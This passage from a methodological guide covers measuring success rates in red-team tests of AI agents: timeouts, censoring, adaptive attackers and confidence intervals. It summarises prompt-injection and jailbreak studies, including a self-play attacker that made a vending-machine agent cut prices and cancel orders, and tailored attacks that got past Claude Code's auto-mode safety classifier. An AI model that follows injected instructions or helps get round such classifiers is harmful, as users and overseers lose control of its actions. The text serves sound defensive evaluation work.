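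Fuzzing tools had the same problem. AFL, the fuzzer whose crash counts Klees and colleagues checked, used very short time limits to avoid slow parts of the program and saved inputs that exceeded them as "hangs". Zalewski (2017) explained in *new in AFL 2.41b* that most of these inputs were only slightly slow or had met a random delay in the operating system. From that version on, AFL reran a suspicious input with a longer limit and recorded a hang only if the rerun took more than a second. To save time, AFL reran only inputs that seemed to trigger new behavior, so it could miss some real hangs.

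Its successor AFL++ saves crashes and hangs in separate folders. According to AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, it also counts all timeouts, including inputs that were too slow for the fuzzer but not slow enough to be hangs. Red teams could record their results this way, since a single "timeout" column mixes real weaknesses with meaningless delays.

A harmless control request can show whether the target was slow for everyone. The team sends the target a routine question before, during and after the attack and records how long each answer takes. cargo-mutants, a tool that plants small bugs in a program to see whether the program's tests catch them, uses a similar baseline. It times the tests on the unmodified program and by default allows each modified version five times as long, with a minimum of 20 seconds (cargo-mutants, *Hangs and timeouts*).

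The harmless control question can mislead if the attack has exhausted a server that both requests share, because the control will then be slow too. Running a second copy of the target on separate hardware avoids this, because the attack slows only one copy while an outage at the model provider slows both.

| Cause | Log | Replay with a longer limit | Control on a separate copy | How to count the attempt |
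|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker used up its budget | Little waiting, many turns | Continues normally | Normal speed | Defended within the budget |
| Slow infrastructure | Mostly waiting, few turns | Usually runs at normal speed | Slow | No verdict |
| Attack made the target hang | One very long step, or a loop | Hangs again | Normal speed | Breach if denial of service is the goal, otherwise no verdict |

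### Limits in test software

Inspect can put six kinds of limit on an attempt, which UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes:

| Limit | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Time | Clock time, including all waiting |
| Working time | Clock time minus waiting, such as the pause before a retry |
| Messages | Every message in the conversation, including results from tools |
| Turns | Replies generated by a model |
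| Tokens | The pieces of text that the models read and write |
| Cost | Tokens converted into money at prices the tester supplies |

When an attempt reaches a limit, Inspect stops it and scores whatever exists at that point, nearly always as "incorrect", instead of recording an error. If a red-team test scores successful attacks as "correct", every timeout therefore counts as a successful defense unless the attacker had already succeeded. This is right when the attacker has used up its budget, but it also makes the target look safer when the servers are slow.

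The separate limit on working time largely solves this. If a rate limit holds up an attempt for 20 minutes, those minutes count toward clock time but not working time, so the attacker still gets its full working time. But Inspect can't measure some kinds of work, such as programs that an agent runs in the background, so an attempt can go on much longer than its working limit. With some model providers, working time also wrongly includes retries. UK AISI tells testers to always set a clock limit as well, and its example combines 10 minutes of working time with 30 minutes of clock time.

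These two limits also help explain a timeout, because Inspect's log records which type of limit stopped the attempt, as UK AISI's *inspect ai.event* shows. An attempt that reached its working limit had its full budget. If it hit the clock limit first, it either spent a long time waiting or did work that Inspect couldn't see, and the team should look at it more closely.

Token and cost limits need care in a red-team test. Inspect adds up the tokens of all the models used in an attempt, so a target that writes long answers can use up the attacker's budget. By default it also counts the text a model reads, and later turns use up the budget faster because a model usually rereads the whole conversation on every turn. Testers can choose to count only the text the models write. A turn limit avoids both problems, but it counts a one-line message the same as a ten-page document.

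Sometimes an attempt hangs and the whole test has to stop. By default, Inspect marks the attempts that were still running as cancelled and runs them again on the next retry. UK AISI warns that this can loop forever if the same few attempts hang each time. The tester can instead record them as errors and close the test, with a cap such as 10% of all attempts. If more attempts than that were still running, Inspect doesn't record them as errors, because the cause may be an outage at the provider. A red team should replay unfinished attempts before recording them as errors, since an input that hangs the target on every try may be a denial-of-service weakness.

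### How much infrastructure can change a score

These settings can change the measured success rate of coding agents. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, under six settings for memory and processing power. The strictest setting killed the agent's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the loosest had no cap. From the strictest setting to the loosest, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points, as much as the widest gap that Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs.

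Most of this gain came from agents using methods that need a lot of memory, not from rescuing attempts that had crashed. When Anthropic raised the cap to three times the recommended amount, the test became more reliable, with errors falling to 2.1%. The success rate didn't change by more than chance could explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the test became easier because agents had enough memory for these methods, and success rose faster than errors fell.

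Time limits can have a larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with the Codex harness than with Terminus-2. When the researchers allowed up to 32 times the original time, most of this gap disappeared, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5 points. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower. At the longest limit, few attempts timed out except with some small models, so most of the remaining failures were on tasks that the agents couldn't do even with the extra time.

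*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that slow servers, retries and shared network connections used up time that agents needed for their tasks. Removing the limits on time and memory raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by about 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a handful of tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Gains for individual models varied more widely, from 0.7 to 11.9 points across the 13 with results for both conditions. With the limits, GPT-5.2 scored 6 points below its coding variant, GPT-5.2-codex, but without them it scored 1 point above. Each of these scores has a margin of error of more than 4 points.

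None of these tests involved an attacker. But an agent that follows a planted instruction also needs time and memory to carry out the harmful task, so tight limits and busy servers probably lower attack success rates too. If so, a developer could report a lower attack success rate after moving the test to slower machines, even if the product hadn't changed.

An interrupted run can be counted or excluded according to whether the agent caused the interruption. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, excludes runs interrupted by outside API failures or by the infrastructure, but counts runs in which the agent itself used up the memory.

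### What a cut-off attempt still shows

An attempt that slow servers stop after ten minutes has no verdict, but it still shows that the attacker hadn't succeeded in those ten minutes. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored, because any breach would come after the cut-off, which is to the right on a timeline. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a study early, and they often deal with it using the Kaplan-Meier estimator.

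The method moves along the timeline and stops at each breach. There it compares the number of breaches, d, with the number of attempts still running just before that moment, n. The share of running attempts that resisted is 1 − d/n. Multiplying these shares gives the chance of resisting up to time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × ...

The estimated chance of a breach by time t is 1 − S(t). An attempt that times out counts toward n only until it is cut off.

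Suppose a red team makes ten attempts, each with a limit of 30 minutes. Three breach the target, at minutes 5, 12 and 20. Server problems cut off two attempts at minute 10 and another at minute 15. The other four run for the full 30 minutes without a breach.

| Minute | What happened | Running just before | Share that resisted | Chance of no breach so far |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1 breach | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
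| 10 | 2 cut off | 9 | | 90% |
| 12 | 1 breach | 7 | 6/7 | 77% |
| 15 | 1 cut off | 6 | | 77% |
| 20 | 1 breach | 5 | 4/5 | 62% |
| 30 | 4 reach the limit | 4 | | 62% |

The estimated chance of a breach within 30 minutes is therefore 38%. Counting the three cut-off attempts as defended would give 3 out of 10, or 30%, which is too low if any of them would have succeeded with more time. Dropping them would give 3 out of 7, or 43%. This is too high on average, because it removes only attempts that hadn't yet breached the target.

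The same calculation corrects an earlier example, in which a fault stopped half of 100 runs at the midpoint. Keeping only the early breaches from those runs gave 27% instead of the true 20%. In the first half, 10 of the 100 runs breach. The fault then removes 45 runs that haven't breached, and 5 of the remaining 45 breach in the second half. The chance of resisting throughout is 90/100 × 40/45, or 80%, so the estimate counts the early breaches without giving them too much weight and comes to exactly 20%.

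Clock time is a poor unit for this calculation if slow servers caused the timeouts. An attempt may have lasted ten minutes but included only two turns, so the target hardly faced an attack. Turns, or minutes excluding server delays, measure the attacker's effort better.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counts attack plans instead of minutes. The researchers gave an automated attacker up to ten plans for each of 176 harmful requests and recorded which plan first succeeded. When all ten failed, they treated the request as right-censored at ten. If no request is cut off earlier, the Kaplan-Meier estimate equals the share of requests breached within a given number of plans, so the method matters only when some attempts are cut off before others.

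Talokar and colleagues also turn each curve into one number by adding up the share of requests breached within one plan, within two plans, and so on up to ten. Suppose an attacker breaches half of the requests on each of two targets, and every breach takes one plan on the first target and ten on the second. The success rate within ten plans is 50% for both, but the sum is 5 for the first target and 0.5 for the second. In their English-language tests, the five target models ranked in the same order regardless of how many plans the attacker was allowed.

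Researchers who compare fuzzers use the same approach. *Magma* (2020), a benchmark of real bugs, ran seven fuzzers ten times each on every program and used Kaplan-Meier curves to account for bugs that a fuzzer hadn't found when time ran out. *Make out like a (Multi-Armed) Bandit* (2023) gives the average time that a bug stayed hidden across ten 72-hour sessions. It marks bugs that a fuzzer never found with a special symbol, because an average of 72 hours could also describe a bug found at the very end. A red-team report likewise needs to distinguish a goal that the attacker reached at the last minute from one that it never reached.

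### When cut-offs are related to breaches

The Kaplan-Meier estimate is reliable only if the cut-offs are unrelated to the chance of a breach. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that patients who drop out of a medical study must have the same future risk as those who stay. For a red team, an attempt cut off at minute 10 must have been as likely to succeed later, had it continued, as an attempt still running at that point.

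A random outage usually meets this condition. But if successful attacks make the agent do a lot of slow work, the time limit will tend to cut off attempts that were about to succeed, and the estimate will be too low. If the attacker gives up whenever it makes no progress, the abandoned attempts had little chance of success, and the estimate will be too high. In the example with ten attempts, the result would be 60% if all three cut-off attempts had succeeded and 30% if none had. The team should report this range alongside the 38% estimate, because the estimate depends on an assumption that the ten results can't confirm.

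The condition can also fail when a team pools different goals. If an outage interrupts only attempts at goals that the attacker could never reach, the method treats those attempts as if they were as likely to succeed as the rest, so it overstates the risk. Calculating a separate curve for each goal avoids this if every goal has enough attempts.

### The eight timeouts in the hypothetical test

All eight timeouts fell on goals 7 to 10, which look clean but have only two verdicts each. That is weak evidence of safety, since an attack that works 30% of the time fails twice in a row 49% of the time. The table doesn't give the times of the cut-offs, so the team can't calculate a Kaplan-Meier estimate from it. The result depends on what caused the timeouts:

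| Cause of all eight timeouts | Rate per attempt with a verdict | Goals breached at least once |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker used up its budget | 12 of 90 (13%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Slow infrastructure | 12 of 82 (15%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Attack made the target hang, and this was the goal | 20 of 90 (22%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Start times are a good first check. If all eight timeouts happened in the same two runs, within the same hour, an outage is the likely cause. If they were spread over all five runs but affected only these four goals, the attacks or the goals are the more likely cause. In that case, the team should replay the saved attacks alongside a routine customer question.

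The team needs 12 more completed attempts to give goals 7 to 10 five verdicts each, like goals 11 to 20, if slow infrastructure caused the eight timeouts. It needs only four more if the logs show that the attacker had used up its budget in all eight timed-out runs.

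## Attackers that change their approach between runs

In the hypothetical test with 20 goals, the attacker started each run afresh, so the team could treat a goal's five attempts as repeats of one experiment. Many real attackers are adaptive, meaning that they change their approach in response to what the target did earlier. For example, someone whose email fails to hijack an AI agent on Monday can use anything they learned from the agent's reply to write a better one on Tuesday.

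### Three levels of adaptation

An attacker can adapt within an attempt by reading each reply before choosing the next message. This causes no statistical problem if every attempt starts from the same point, because the team counts whole attempts and nothing learned in one attempt carries over to the next.

An attacker can also use what it learned from one attempt at a goal in the next. The target starts each attempt with a new conversation, but the attacker still has the transcripts of its failures. Its later attempts are then more likely to succeed than its earlier ones, which makes the earlier estimator for ASR@k unreliable. Goal 3 in the hypothetical test had two breaches in five attempts, for an estimated ASR@2 of 70%. An adaptive attacker could produce the same record by failing three times and then succeeding twice, without breaching the goal in its first two attempts. The team has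 to keep such attempts in order and count the goals breached within the first k. To see how much that count varies, the team has to repeat the whole series, clearing the attacker's memory before each repeat.

An attacker can also carry what it learned from one run into the next, for example when a developer retrains the attacker model on its own successful attacks. Five such runs are stages of a single campaign, so their pooled success rate is an average over five attackers of different skill.

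Replacing the attacker is different from an attacker adapting. The AI4I study used a new attacker model against Fable 5.1, and the switch was unrelated to how earlier targets had responded. A change in the target, such as a new filter, isn't adaptation by the attacker either, although it can alter the count just as much.

### Why a breach count rises

Suppose an attacker breaches 3 of 20 goals in run 1 and 9 in run 5. It may have learned from the earlier runs. But the developer may also have weakened the target by rewriting its instructions, or the red team may have raised the limit from 10 attempts per goal to 50. Three extra tests on the current target can separate these causes:

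| Cause of the rise | Replay of attacks from run 1 | Attacker without memory, run 1's budget | Attacker without memory, run 5's budget |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attacker learned | Same success rate as before | About 3 goals | About 3 goals |
| Target became weaker | Higher success rate | About 9 goals | About 9 goals |
| Budget grew | Same success rate as before | About 3 goals | About 9 goals |

The team should replay a sample of run 1's attacks soon after run 1 and keep the results as a baseline for the later replay. The sample should include failed attacks, because the successful ones worked partly by luck and would probably succeed less often on a second try even if nothing had changed. Each test also needs repeating, because several causes can act at once and a rise from three goals to nine could be partly chance.

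### Fifteen attempts with and without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measures how much an attacker gains from earlier attempts. It has 21 scenarios in which a model does a small job, such as reviewing code or answering support tickets, while the attacker controls part of the input. A program checks the output for a forbidden result.

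Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and target. For every scenario and pairing, the researchers ran five series of up to 15 attempts, which makes 945 series. The target started afresh on each attempt. The attacker saw its earlier messages, the target's replies and feedback from the scoring code, and it stopped at its first success. Scoring the same series at earlier cut-offs gives the share breached within a given number of attempts:

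| Attempts allowed | Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target | All |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives a slightly higher range for 15 attempts, 8.3% to 19.0%, but the figures in the table come from a later version of the paper.

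The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts too few breaches here, although it usually predicted too many for Anthropic's prompt injection tests. With the overall first-attempt rate of 0.3% as p, it gives 4.7% within 15 attempts, less than half the actual 11.4%. The prediction is rough because only three first attempts succeeded, but the timing of the breaches also suggests learning. The second and third attempts added 32 breaches, an average of 16 each. If attempts were independent, the average number of new breaches would fall with each attempt, because the easiest series would end first.

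An attacker might also open with a harmless question to see how the target responds, which would keep the first-attempt rate low whatever the attacker learned later. A control experiment on three scenarios tested the value of memory more directly. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 series, compared with none of 36 for attackers without that history. Both had the same limit of 15 attempts, so extra tries can't explain the gap. Opus 4.6 was the attacker in 11 of the 13 successes and GPT-5.4 in the other two, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how well the attacker uses what it sees.

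Jain and colleagues also tested what happens when the target remembers the earlier messages, which turns a series of separate attempts into one long conversation. They gave the attacker, Opus 4.6, instructions that described the target's memory correctly or incorrectly:

| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Written for a target that starts afresh | 31 of 54 (57%) | 17 of 54 (31%) |
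| Written for a target that remembers | 2 of 54 (4%) | 8 of 54 (15%) |

When the instructions assumed a target that starts afresh, giving the target memory lowered the success rate from 57% to 31%. One likely reason is that a target that can see earlier failed attacks has good grounds to distrust the next one. When the instructions assumed a target that remembers, the rate was higher with memory (15%) than without it (4%), perhaps because those instructions suited only a target with memory. The 57% and the 15% are different measures, although "15 rounds" could describe both. The 57% is the success rate within 15 attempts, whereas the 15% is the success rate of single attempts with up to 15 turns.

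Changing the attacker model affected the success rate about as much as changing the target. Across all targets, GPT-5.4 succeeded as the attacker in 17 of 315 series (5.4%), Gemini 2.5 Pro in 38 (12.1%) and Opus 4.6 in 53 (16.8%).

The paper recommends pooling several attackers because the three together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the pool also had three times the budget. The paper merges only exact duplicates, and every successful series produced a different text, so the number of distinct inputs was the number of successes. Against Opus 4.6, the best attacker had 15 successes in 105 series and the pool had 25 in 315. At the best attacker's rate, 315 series would have produced about 45 successes. The better argument for pooling is that attackers succeeded on different tasks. In a scenario with a merchant in a game, Opus 4.6 as the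 attacker failed in all five series against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in all five.

Even that contrast didn't hold in the baseline condition of another experiment, where Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the merchant scenario in 10 of 15 series. Providers can update a model without changing its name, and the researchers didn't record which revision answered each request. A gap this large between the experiments could also arise by chance in at least one of the 18 combinations of scenario and target that both covered.

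### Finding an attack and measuring it

A search for attacks tests whether any attack works. Measuring how often a particular attack works requires data collected separately from the search, because the search keeps the attacks that did well, and some of them did well by luck.

Suppose a red team writes 50 variants of an attack and tries each one five times. Every variant has the same 20% chance of success per attempt. The chance that a given variant succeeds at least three times out of five is:

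10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 5.8%

The chance that none of the 50 variants scores three out of five or better is 0.942^50, or 5%, so there is a 95% chance that at least one does. There is a 29% chance that at least one scores four or better. The team could truthfully report that its best attack "worked in 60% of attempts", although no variant works more than 20% of the time.

A frozen replay corrects this. If the team runs the chosen variant 50 more times without changing it, about ten runs (20%) will succeed. Including the original five attempts, with their three successes, would raise the rate to 24%.

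Searching is still worthwhile when some attacks really are better than others. Suppose 45 of the variants work 10% of the time and five work 60% of the time. On average, about four variants will succeed in at least three of their five runs, and nine in ten of those will come from the 60% group. Their average success rate will be about 71% in the search and about 55% in fresh replays, so the search results overstate how well the selected variants work.

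The same exaggeration can make a useless fix look effective. If a team picks an attack that succeeded 60% of the time by luck, changes the target and then sees the attack succeed 20% of the time, the team may conclude that the change cut the success rate by two thirds. Replaying the attack equally often on the old and new versions of the target avoids this mistake.

Adaptive attackers are another reason to report search attempts and replays separately. If an attacker fails 60 times, then finds an attack that works 80% of the time and keeps using it, it will have about 32 breaches after 100 attempts (32%) and about 112 after 200 (56%). The target is equally weak throughout, but the rate depends mostly on when the team stopped. It would be more useful to report that the attacker needed 61 attempts to find a working attack, and that the attack then succeeded in, say, 41 of 50 replays.

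Jain and colleagues ran such replays on 62 series that had ended in a breach. They kept the messages fixed and sent each sequence three times to each of the three models. A sequence worked in 125 of 186 trials (67%) against the model it had originally breached, and in 44 of 372 trials (12%) against the other two models. Each trial could use every message in the sequence, about seven on average, so a single message would succeed less than 67% of the time.

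How often an attack transferred depended on the model it was found on. Sequences found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but sequences found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

Choosing scenarios by their results can inflate measured success rates, just as choosing attacks that way can. After seeing the first results, the researchers repeated three scenarios with more series. Opus 4.6 leaked another user's password in 9 of the 15 original series (60%) and 30 of the 60 new ones (50%). Gemini accepted a paper on the basis of forged authority in 8 of 15 (53%) and then 26 of 60 (43%). GPT-5.4 carried out a forbidden smart-home action in 2 of 15 (13%) and then 4 of 60 (7%). All three weaknesses appeared again, but at lower rates. Chance could explain any one of these drops, and some decline is normal when researchers repeat scenarios because their first results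 stood out.

Frozen replays work less well when the attack is a long conversation. The saved second message responds to a reply that the target may not give this time, so the replay can fail even though a live attacker would have adjusted and succeeded. The benchmark avoided this problem because it sent every message to a target that started afresh. For long conversations, the team can instead restart the attacker several times with the same plan, and should label the result as a test of the plan.

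### Published defenses against tailored attacks

A low success rate for fixed attacks can rise sharply when the attacker knows the defense. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses, but attacks tuned to each defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

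The team had three kinds of automated attack and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, it chose the method it thought most likely to work. Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's task. The ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against them, but an automated search reached more than 95% against both. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of prompt injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that try to detect attacks, three let through more than 90%, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

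An attacker's success can depend on what it knows about the defense as well as on feedback from it. MELON, another of the 12 defenses, runs the model a second time to check whether outside text has influenced its actions. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% when it knew MELON's full design. A report on an adaptive test should therefore state what the attacker knew at the start.

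These percentages describe a well-equipped attacker, because Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defense could be broken and so assumed large computing resources. The 96% isn't the chance that an ordinary attacker's next message will work. It's also unclear how much of the increase came from adaptation, since the budget rose at the same time. The control experiment with and without memory separates the two better, although it is far smaller. The results can't be used to rank the 12 defenses, because the team tested each one using the test from its original paper.

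The researchers checked every attack by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the automatic judge. The result therefore supports their main conclusion, that good scores on a fixed set of attacks are weak evidence that a defense will withstand a determined attacker. They consider an evaluation convincing only if the evaluators tried as hard as possible to break the defense and failed.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time, with one success by anyone counting for the whole group. People therefore found attacks that the search had missed, but this doesn't show that a typical participant was better than the search.

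### An attacker trained by self-play

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained by playing against a collection of other models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid breach, and the defending models earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

Success rates during such training are hard to interpret because both sides are changing. If the attacker succeeds 30% of the time in both the first week and the last, both sides may have improved a lot, or neither may have improved. Measuring one side's progress requires keeping the other side fixed.

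OpenAI did this in both directions. With GPT-5.1 as a fixed target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios in a copy of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, compared with 13% for human attackers. GPT-Red wasn't trained on these scenarios. The announcement doesn't give the number of attempts on each side, so the gap may reflect more attempts as well as greater skill.

OpenAI found that GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often against each new model, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure is an average over all attempts, while the 84% is a share of scenarios, so the two can't be compared. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The test environments were new to the model but the attacker's style was not, so the 0.05% may be a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol would perform against other attackers.

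In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first practiced on a simulation, where it could observe how the agent used its tools, and then attacked the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at $0.50, and canceling another customer's order. This is strong evidence that the agent was vulnerable, but a reported success rate of three out of three would leave out the practice attempts. A limit on attempts against the live product may therefore not stop an attacker that can practice on a copy.

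### Claude Code's auto mode

In August 2026, two kinds of test gave opposite impressions of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had no access to the scenarios beforehand. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the rival product Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded with a similar automatic reviewer and 19.03% without one.

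Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not in the reported comparison. The test therefore measured how well attacks built for one target worked on others. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, attacks also succeeded much less often on other targets than on their original target.

In the same announcement, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models is 0.09% with auto mode off and no additional safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two breaches in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce no breach about half the time, even without auto mode. The zero result is therefore weak evidence of how much auto mode contributes, though it is good evidence that these attacks rarely work on these models.

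When the announcement appeared, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. A few days later, veganmosfet (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that a tailored attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in six of ten trials.

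Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, tested whether the zero would hold up against a targeted attack. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported success rates of 60% to 80% and noted the small sample. Crosley gives the exact counts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*: three of five runs for the main attack, and three of five and four of five for two configurations of another version, for a total of ten successes in 15 runs.

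Rehberger called his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Anthropic told him the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". It closed his report as "Informative", meaning it didn't treat the finding as a vulnerability to fix. Its August announcement had already said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that users review actions themselves when the stakes are high. Rehberger sees the zero and this response as mixed messages, but Crosley thinks both can be true, and that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product.

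The two results can both be right because they come from different attacks. The zero breaches in 720 attempts came from a fixed collection of attacks developed on an older model, while the ten in 15 came from a few attacks that someone built for this product. Adding them would give ten in 735, or 1.4%, which isn't the success rate for either set of attacks. Even for attacks like those in the collection, zero breaches in 720 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

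The attacks may also have differed in kind. Willison (2026) updated *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, his post on Rehberger's work, to agree with a reader that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. If so, even a much larger set of ordinary prompt injections might not have revealed the weakness.

Rehberger's counts have limits too. They cover only the finished versions, not the work of developing them. In the example with 50 equally weak variants, about three would succeed in at least three of five runs by luck. Nothing suggests that Rehberger tried that many, but five runs per version are too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 30% one, and fresh replays would give a more accurate estimate. Even a 20% success rate would be bad news for a user who wants to know whether auto mode can stop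 a determined attacker.

Replaying the saved attack today would test a changed target, because on September 1 Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that narrowed what auto mode approves by itself. As Crosley points out, Anthropic didn't state in the release notes whether the changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. If the attack now failed, the July and August results would still hold for the versions tested then.

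### Fixed and adaptive attacks in the same report

A fixed set of attacks gives every target the same test. Other teams can repeat it, and a developer can rerun it after every update to check for regressions. It can also track progress on one kind of attack. For example, OpenAI reports that one class of attacks found by an early version of GPT-Red succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

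A fixed set of attacks can exaggerate the relative vulnerability of the model on which they were found. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 saved attack sequences, which succeeded in 61% of trials against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had found 38 of those sequences on Gemini itself, and with those removed, the rate fell to 40%. Gemini still did worst of the three models, but by a smaller margin. A fixed set also becomes less useful once developers have trained on it, since the training may have made the target resist those particular attacks without making it harder to attack in general.

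Keeping part of the attack set secret helps with this. Anthropic describes a two-week project in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety organization, gave it a set of attacks that auto mode had missed. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier caught about half of the ones it had missed before the change, and missed about 2% of the ones it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the classifier to them.

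Adaptive attackers act more like a motivated opponent, and they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed set. Their results are harder to compare, because a low success rate may mean a strong target or a weak attacker. An attacker model that refuses to pursue certain ideas will never test them, which is one reason Jain and colleagues still recommend human red teams.

A report can include both kinds of test if it keeps their counts apart. The following hypothetical results compare two versions of a product. The same attacker model starts with an empty memory on every goal and has up to 50 attempts at it, and the team then replays the best attack found on each version:

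| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed set, one attempt per attack | 24 of 200 attacks | 6 of 200 attacks |
| Adaptive search, within 1 attempt | 2 of 20 goals | 0 of 20 goals |
| Adaptive search, within 50 attempts | 9 of 20 goals | 8 of 20 goals |
| Fresh replays of the best attack | 31 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The update stopped most of the known attacks, and casual attackers would probably succeed less often against the new version. But an attacker with 50 attempts still reaches almost as many goals, and the best attack it finds works about as reliably as before. Someone who saw only the results from the fixed set of attacks would conclude that the update had removed three quarters of the risk.

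The team should add the attacks found on the new version to the next fixed set, but still report the original 200 separately so that old and new results remain comparable.

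## Uncertainty and comparison between reports

In the hypothetical test with 20 goals, 14.6% of the attempts that received a verdict were breaches. That figure would change by chance if the red team repeated the whole test, and the team has to know by how much before it can claim that one target is safer than another. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. Most formulas for these intervals assume independent observations, but repeated attempts at the same goal are not independent.

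### Why 100 attempts are not 100 observations

Attempts at the same goal tend to end the same way. The attacker breached goal 1 in four of five attempts and never breached goals 11 to 20, so a fifth attempt at any of these goals added little to the first four. The team would have learned more about the target as a whole by trying a new goal.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if two attempts at the same goal agree no more often than two attempts at different goals, and 1 if attempts at the same goal always agree. With m attempts per goal, the correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the design effect:

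design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

For five attempts per goal and r = 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 100 attempts give about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the interval is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as it would be if all 100 were independent.

The verdicts in the hypothetical test imply an r of about 0.35. The goals have between two and five verdicts each, so m is a weighted average, about 4.5. The design effect is 2.2, so the 82 verdicts give about as much information as 37 independent ones.

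Each additional attempt at the same goals adds less to the effective sample size. With 20 goals and r = 0.5, it can't exceed 20 / 0.5 = 40, even with a thousand attempts per goal. Trying 100 unrelated goals once each would give an effective sample size of 100. A team still needs repeats to estimate ASR@k, but if it wants to know how the target handles goals in general, it should use its budget to test more goals.

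Repeated judgments of the same item can also be correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 between the ratings on one benchmark. At those correlations, ten ratings are equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

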